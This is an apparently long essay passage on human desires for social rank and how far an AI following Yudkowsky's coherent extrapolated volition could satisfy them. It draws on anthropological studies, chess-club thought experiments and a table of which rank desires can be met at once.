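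Status may affect the body as well as self-esteem. Among the Tsimane, high-status men had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and were less likely to have respiratory illness, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* explains that people of higher status in rich countries also tend to have more money and better medical care, whereas Tsimane leaders have influence without much extra wealth. This makes the association between status and health among the Tsimane harder to attribute to what money buys. Poor health could still be the cause of low status, since a sick man hunts less and speaks at fewer meetings.

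Different kinds of status also brought different benefits. Men who could win fights and men with prestige both had more children than other men their age, but only the prestigious men's children were more likely to survive. Two men who each rank first in a different hierarchy may therefore benefit very unequally.

The link between status and stress does not appear everywhere. *Status does not predict stress* studied women among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who share food widely and discourage anyone from seeking status. The researchers had trouble finding a scale of status because the women did not differ in wealth or leadership. One measure they chose, a woman's reputation for finding food, did not predict her stress. The women may have differed too little for a link to show. Or low rank may be easier to bear where it does not deprive a person of food or company.

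## What many scales do for extrapolated values, and which desires they leave in conflict

Surveys and field studies show what people want now, with their current knowledge. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would act on what people would want if they had learned and thought much more, and their wishes about rank might then be different.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

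CEV applies this to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if:

- they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better;
- they were more the people they wished they were;
- they had grown up farther together, influencing one another as people do, instead of making up their minds alone.

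Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a better person with the example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred would be horrified by his plan once his hatred had faded, the AI should not count the plan as part of his volition. It would also take into account whether Fred wants a given desire to count, so a man who is ashamed of wanting to outrank his brother could keep that desire out of the calculation.

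The AI would act only where the resulting wishes cohere, which means that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky thought strong, consistent opposition from 10 per cent of people might be enough to stop something that 60 per cent wanted weakly and inconsistently. He also thought that it should be easier to block agreement than to create it, and that the AI should need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. He treated these rules as tentative, and before finishing the essay he had decided that they might belong to a system people would choose later rather than to the AI's starting design.

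Suppose each of the ten members of a chess club still wants to be the only champion after all this reflection. Whichever member the AI considers putting first, that member is in favour and the other nine are against, so their wishes don't cohere on who should win. But all ten may want fair tournaments, good health and a warm room to play in. The AI can't use their wishes to decide who should be champion, but it can still act on everything they agree about.

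### An AI that has to satisfy rank desires

A critic in an online discussion of such AIs illustrated the difficulty by comparing two imaginary ones. One serves people who value things for their properties, like a collector who loves his antique cars even when nobody is looking. The other serves people who value things for their rank, like a yacht owner who cares only that his yacht is the longest. The collector's AI has a hard job because it must find or build a great many cars, but the yacht owner's AI can never finish because each time it lengthens one yacht, it may push another into second place.

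The critic anticipated the reply that people want status only for what it brings them. That is true of some people, but others keep seeking status after they have everything it could bring. The critic also anticipated the reply that the AI should correct such desires, and objected that an AI built to serve human goals can't begin by changing them unless it can tell which goals are real and which are mistakes.

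The critic's evidence came from the memoirs of Hollywood celebrities, who are not typical. Anderson and Hildreth's estimate that about half of the desire for respect is comparative suggests that ordinary people want both to be respected more than others and to be respected regardless of how others rank. An AI would also serve people's other desires, so even those who lost every contest could be far healthier and richer than they are now, and might much prefer that world to this one. The argument therefore shows that an AI can't fully satisfy everyone who wants rank, but not that it can't help them.

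One participant replied that people care about different rankings, so each person can rise on the scale he cares about and gain more than others lose. Suppose a person gains 3 points for a win on the scale he cares about more and 1 point for a win on the other, and loses the same amounts for defeats. Ruth cares more about chess and beats Daniel at it, so she gains 3 points and he loses 1. Daniel cares more about the piano and beats Ruth at it, so he gains 3 and she loses 1. Each ends up 2 points ahead. If both had cared equally about chess and the piano, each would have ended at zero.

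In both cases each of them has one win and one loss. The ranks cancel out, but the satisfaction doesn't when they care about different things. The result holds even if defeats hurt more than victories please. If a defeat hurts *k* times as much, each of them ends with

3 − *k*

points, so both still gain as long as *k* is below 3.

This can work across a whole society only if there are enough scales and each person cares about his rank on the scale he chooses about as much as he would have cared about his rank on a common one. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted the second condition and proposed a test in which the world's best player of some online game is offered a different position that he would also enjoy, with as much general prestige as the hundredth-best tennis player has. The sceptic thought that if the player would accept at once, his rank in the game was only a consolation.

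The test improves on Farrell's example of the elf who would like to impress people in bars, because it doesn't depend on whether the champion likes tennis. But it proves less than the sceptic thought. The champion's answer would show that he cares about general prestige, but not that he is dissatisfied with his position, since someone content with his salary will still accept a larger one.

### Which desires more scales can satisfy

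Whether more scales help a person depends on how specific his desire for rank is. He may want to rank high on a particular scale, above particular people, according to a particular judge, or past a particular threshold. The table applies this to a town of 1,000 people with no tied ranks.

| What the person wants | What stops more scales from helping | How many of the 1,000 can have it at once |
|---|---|---|
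| To be in the top tenth on some scale that his friends value | Nothing in the desire itself | Possibly all |
| To be the richest of all | The scale and the threshold | 1 |
| To be the most powerful of all | The scale and the threshold | 1 |
| To be the best chess player alive | The scale, the reference group and the threshold | At most 1 |
| To be above Daniel at chess | The scale and the rival | 999, but not Daniel's equally determined rival and Daniel both |
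| To be in the top tenth on whichever scale the town values most | The judge and the threshold | 100 |
| To be in the top tenth overall, in the town's opinion | The judge and the threshold | 100 |

A person who wants only to do well on some scale that his friends value can be satisfied by any scale, as long as the people around him care about it. In the earlier calculations, some people were left out because they had the wrong talents or their friends valued the wrong things, but it was logically possible to satisfy them too. A powerful AI could therefore help by teaching people, founding clubs and introducing them to others who would appreciate what they do.

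Having many status hierarchies could not satisfy both Saul and Simon if each wants to be the richest person of all. Saul could gain status by founding a choir, but that would not make him richer than Simon. Comparing himself with a smaller group would help only if he wanted to be the richest man in his street.

The desire to be the most powerful has the same structure, but it also conflicts with other people's wish to run their own lives, even if those people have no interest in rank. Ruth can be the best chess player without telling Daniel what to do, whereas a man who wants power over Daniel needs Daniel to obey. Dividing power among several offices, as Knoll suggested for protecting Walzer's spheres, would spare Daniel and leave nobody the most powerful. That is a good reason to divide power, but it would not satisfy the people who wanted to be the most powerful.

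The usual solutions, a new pursuit or a smaller club, don't help someone who wants to be the best chess player alive, because he wants to excel at chess in particular and to outrank everyone. But his desire conflicts only with the desires of people who want to be the best at chess too. If Ruth wants to be the best chess player alive and Daniel the best pianist, both can succeed. For everyone to succeed this way, there would have to be at least as many pursuits as people, and each person would have to choose a different one. Yudkowsky doubted that the modern world had nearly enough natural specializations for that.

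Desires to beat a named rival can all be satisfied on a single scale unless they form a circle. Suppose Ruth wants to beat Daniel at chess and Daniel wants to beat Miriam. Both get what they want if Ruth comes first, Daniel second and Miriam third. But if Miriam also wants to beat Ruth, at least one of the three must be disappointed.

Several scales can sometimes solve this. In the earlier example of office, wealth and honour, each of the three people led their chosen rival in two of the three spheres, which is enough if they only want to lead in most spheres. A single scale could not have put all three ahead of their chosen rivals. But if Ruth and Daniel each want to lead the other in most spheres, one of them will fail however many spheres there are.

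People who want to rank high on whichever scale their town admires most aren't attached to a particular scale, but they all want the same one at any given time. If the town comes to admire pianists more than chess players, they will leave the chess club and look for piano teachers. A new scale is useless to them until it becomes the most admired one, and then they all compete on it. People who want to rank high on the scale that matters most to them personally don't have this problem, since others can choose different scales.

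The same is true of being in the top tenth overall. Many people can be in it by their own weightings, but only 100 can be in it by a weighting that the whole town shares. Miller hoped that there would be no shared weighting, but then nobody has a high overall rank in the town's opinion.

Most people have never specified their desires this carefully. A young man who says he wants to be somebody may not know whether he means his friends' respect or national fame, and his answer might change from day to day. Yudkowsky calls a volition "spread" when the AI can't predict it and "muddled" when it contradicts itself. In such cases, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave people's options open. Giving the young man several ways to earn respect would do that better than choosing one for him.

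### Whether abundance would help

Greater wealth would not change the numbers in the table. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved" world in which superintelligent machines have made human labour unnecessary and people can have almost anything they want. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that even this technology could not supply on demand either positional goods, such as first place in a contest, or control over other people. Bostrom discusses both limits, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underestimates how much they matter.

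The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* similarly predicts that people will still value outdoing other people even if machines surpass everyone in art, music and sport. If Hirsch was right about rich societies, an AI that made everyone rich might make conflicts over rank more prominent by removing most other conflicts.

Chess gives some reason for optimism. Computers have played better than the world champion for many years, and people still compete to be world champion. Players know about the computers but don't include them in their reference group. This suggests that people can know about a better performer and still enjoy ranking first among those they compare themselves with.

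### What better-informed people would want

Nobody can check what people would want under Yudkowsky's conditions. He discouraged speculation about it, asking members of one mailing list to donate $10 to his institute for the right to argue about it for 48 hours. The limits in the table hold regardless, since no AI can make Ruth and Daniel each a better player than the other. But idealization might change how many people have the desires near the bottom of the table.

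More knowledge would end any satisfaction that depends on ignorance, such as the pride Nozick's village basketball player felt before he saw a professional play. But learning that someone plays better does not by itself change whom a person wants to be compared with.

Wilkinson conceded in his Cato Institute article that his contented high-school quarterback would feel lower if he were ever in a room with Peyton Manning. This matters for CEV because knowing more might only require the quarterback to read about Manning, but growing up farther together with the rest of humanity might put them in the same room. The second condition was meant to bring out the social influences that make people kinder, but it could also enlarge everyone's reference group and make local success less satisfying.

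Akerlof's model gives another reason to expect this, because in it contact leads pupils to value the same activity. If the same happened to all of humanity, people might come to share a ranking of scales. They might equally come to respect a wider range of pursuits as they understood them better. We can't tell from Akerlof's model or Yudkowsky's essay which effect would be larger.

Better thinking could also weaken people's satisfaction with their local rank. Zell and Alicke's students judged themselves mainly by their rank in a group of five, even when they also knew their percentile in the university. If a student wants to know how good she is, judging herself this way is a mistake, and an idealized version of her would look at the percentile. If she wants the respect of the other four, the percentile is irrelevant and she can stay satisfied. The experiments don't show how many students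 wanted each of these things, so they don't show how much satisfaction with local rank would survive better thinking.

Some people would disown their desire for rank if they were more the people they wished they were. A man who wants to outdo his brother out of envy may be glad to lose that desire, as Fred would be glad to lose his hatred of Steve. But many athletes are proud of wanting to win and would want that desire to count. Nozick found it bizarre to want to be holier than everyone else, but few people think that about wanting to be the fastest runner. Reflection might therefore end competition over piety and leave competition over running much as it is.

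One participant in the online discussion thought that even a film star would, after extrapolation, understand that not everyone can have high status, and would accept some compromise. The star would surely understand this, but Ruth and Daniel already do. Understanding that their desires conflict may make them willing to bargain without making either of them want to win less. Knowledge would help more if the conflict were imaginary, for example if Daniel had never minded losing to Ruth.

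### Satisfying a desire or replacing it

Suppose Daniel wants to be the best chess player in town, fails, takes up the piano and becomes the best pianist in town. People admire him, and he no longer minds that he isn't the best at chess. It is unclear whether he got what he wanted or came to want something else.

One answer is that Daniel got what he wanted, which was to be admired for excelling at something. On this view, chess was just the first place he looked for admiration, as box A was where Fred looked for the diamond. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* supports this by observing that people pursue status whether their culture awards it for money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success. If one general drive lies behind all these ambitions, a person who moves from chess to the piano has found another way to satisfy it.

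The other answer is that Daniel's desire was about chess. He wanted to be the best chess player in town, and he never was. His contentment shows that the desire has gone away, not that it was fulfilled. If a man wants to marry Miriam, she refuses him, and he later marries someone else happily, we don't say that he wanted to marry someone else all along.

The evolutionary explanation does not settle the matter, because what causes a desire can differ from what the desire is for. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception may be getting exactly what they want. Similarly, Daniel's interest in chess may have grown out of a general drive for status and still be an interest in chess itself.

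I think the right answer varies from person to person, and two questions help to decide it.

A man who wants to be first at chess might be satisfied with first place at the piano, depending on why he chose chess. The piano can probably satisfy the same desire if he joined the chess club because it was the only club in town, but probably not if he loved the game. His answer to an offer made beforehand also matters. If he would have gladly given up chess for first place at the piano, then chess was never essential to what he wanted.

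The distinction matters greatly for an AI that must satisfy people's current desires, because replacing those desires would be cheating, but it matters less for CEV. If Daniel would make the change himself after learning more, and would be glad of it, the AI can act on the desire he would end up with. Yudkowsky would still want to know how far that desire is from what Daniel wants today. He calls the distance short if Daniel would readily agree once someone explained the change, and long if Daniel would find it incomprehensible. The AI should act less confidently as the distance grows.

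Who makes the change matters too. One participant disliked the idea of an AI persuading the whole world to give up rank desires, but saw nothing wrong with people persuading one another to take more pleasure in activities that everyone can enjoy. People do this already. Daniel can argue with a friend who suggests the piano, but he would be less likely to win an argument with a superintelligent machine.

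### Other ways out

Several people have suggested ways to satisfy rank desires without finding more scales, such as creating artificial people who rank below everybody else. In a town of 1,000, adding 9,000 of them would put every original resident in the top tenth on any scale. The order among the original residents would stay the same, so this wouldn't help anyone who wanted to be first or to beat a particular neighbour.

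It would also work only if the residents cared about outranking the newcomers. If the newcomers have no minds, outranking them may mean little. If they do have minds, the town has created 9,000 people in order to look down on them, and they may resent it. Designers might make them content with low rank, but residents who want admiration from people capable of judging them might not value it from people designed to give it.

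Another suggestion is to give people the feeling of high status directly, with drugs or in a simulated world where each person believes he is on top. This would satisfy someone who wants only the feeling, but not someone who wants to be the best player, since feeling that he is the best does not make him so. Extrapolation also assumes that people know more, so they would no longer hold the false belief. The critic who imagined the two AIs argued that an AI could not remove the competitive element from the experience of status without changing what people value. That is plausible for people who care about actually being ahead, but it would need evidence for those who care about the feeling.

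In one variation, people take turns. If ten club members were each champion for one week in ten, and a drug made the winning weeks feel ten times as long, each member would feel like the champion for just over half of his life. However, the members would have to play badly on purpose during other people's turns, and, as with ordinary turn-taking, this would not satisfy anyone who wants to be the best player now.

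An AI could instead preserve today's ranking wherever people's desires for rank conflict, and satisfy everyone's other desires as fully as it could. The argument for this is that people with high status may have to cooperate before anyone can build such an AI, and they might refuse if they would lose their position. Others replied that the benefits would outweigh the loss, just as an ordinary middle-class life today may be better than a king's life six thousand years ago. It is hard to say how many kings would have agreed. One participant cited Kim Jong Il, who kept North Korea closed although opening it would have made the country richer, but he already had most of the luxuries that money could buy.

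Keeping the existing order satisfies the people at the top, but everyone else's only reason to accept it is that they lose no rank. It also resembles the government support for monopoly hierarchies that *Polycentric Status Contests* describes. Yudkowsky's answer to a man called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the whole world, also applies here. Yudkowsky asks what general advice people would give to the AI's programmers if they could not mention their own names. Only Dennis gains from a rule that favours him, and most people would likewise gain nothing from favouring whoever is already on top.

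Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI, questioned whether competition for status is zero-sum at all.

 

His argument uses the speculative idea that people may differ in "measure", which is roughly how much of reality a person's experience makes up. Someone might have more measure if more simulations of him exist, for example. Suppose Ruth has a measure of 2 and Daniel a measure of 1, and the winner of a contest gains 10 points while the loser loses 10. If Ruth wins, the weighted total is

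2 × 10 − 1 × 10 = 10.

If Daniel wins, the total is −10. The contest is therefore no longer zero-sum, and the total is higher when the person with more measure wins.

A commenter objected that two people in the same conversation are parts of a single process, so it would be strange for one to be more real than the other. If somebody ran a thousand simulations of a famous man, each would also contain the people he was talking to. A simpler problem is that the argument, even if right, doesn't help satisfy more desires for rank, because Ruth and Daniel still can't both win. Measure affects whose victory counts for more, and each would have a motive to believe it was their own.

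Wei Dai also mentioned a reason for giving rank desires some weight that requires no strange assumptions about reality. A person can think of his values as members of a moral parliament who bargain over what he does. The members who care about rank should sometimes get their way, when this does little harm to the others. Ruth's parliament might let her spend her Saturdays at tournaments but forbid her to spread rumours about Daniel. Their desires would still conflict, but the conflict would be less harmful.

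The most radical solution is for people to remove their desires for rank. Bostrom expects human nature to become "entirely malleable" once technology is advanced enough. If all ten members of the chess club agreed to stop wanting to be champion, their conflict would end. But each member would best satisfy his present desires if the other nine changed and he did not, so they would need an enforceable agreement. An AI could enforce it, but only if all ten wanted it to.

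Such an agreement might not last among their descendants. Schwitzgebel argues that a future without competition to reproduce would be unstable, because a single lineage that multiplied quickly would restart the competition. If a desire to outdo others helped that lineage spread, the desire would spread too. But he also notes that evolution often rewards cooperation and may favour benevolence or artistic taste, so his argument gives no particular reason to expect the desire for rank to prevail.

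An AI could also leave the contests to the people in them. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to set a few background rules that everyone could understand, rather than manage the details of their lives. It might make sure that nobody who lost a contest went without food, medical care or the chance to enter a different one. The ten chess players could all agree to that and go on playing, though only one of them could be champion.
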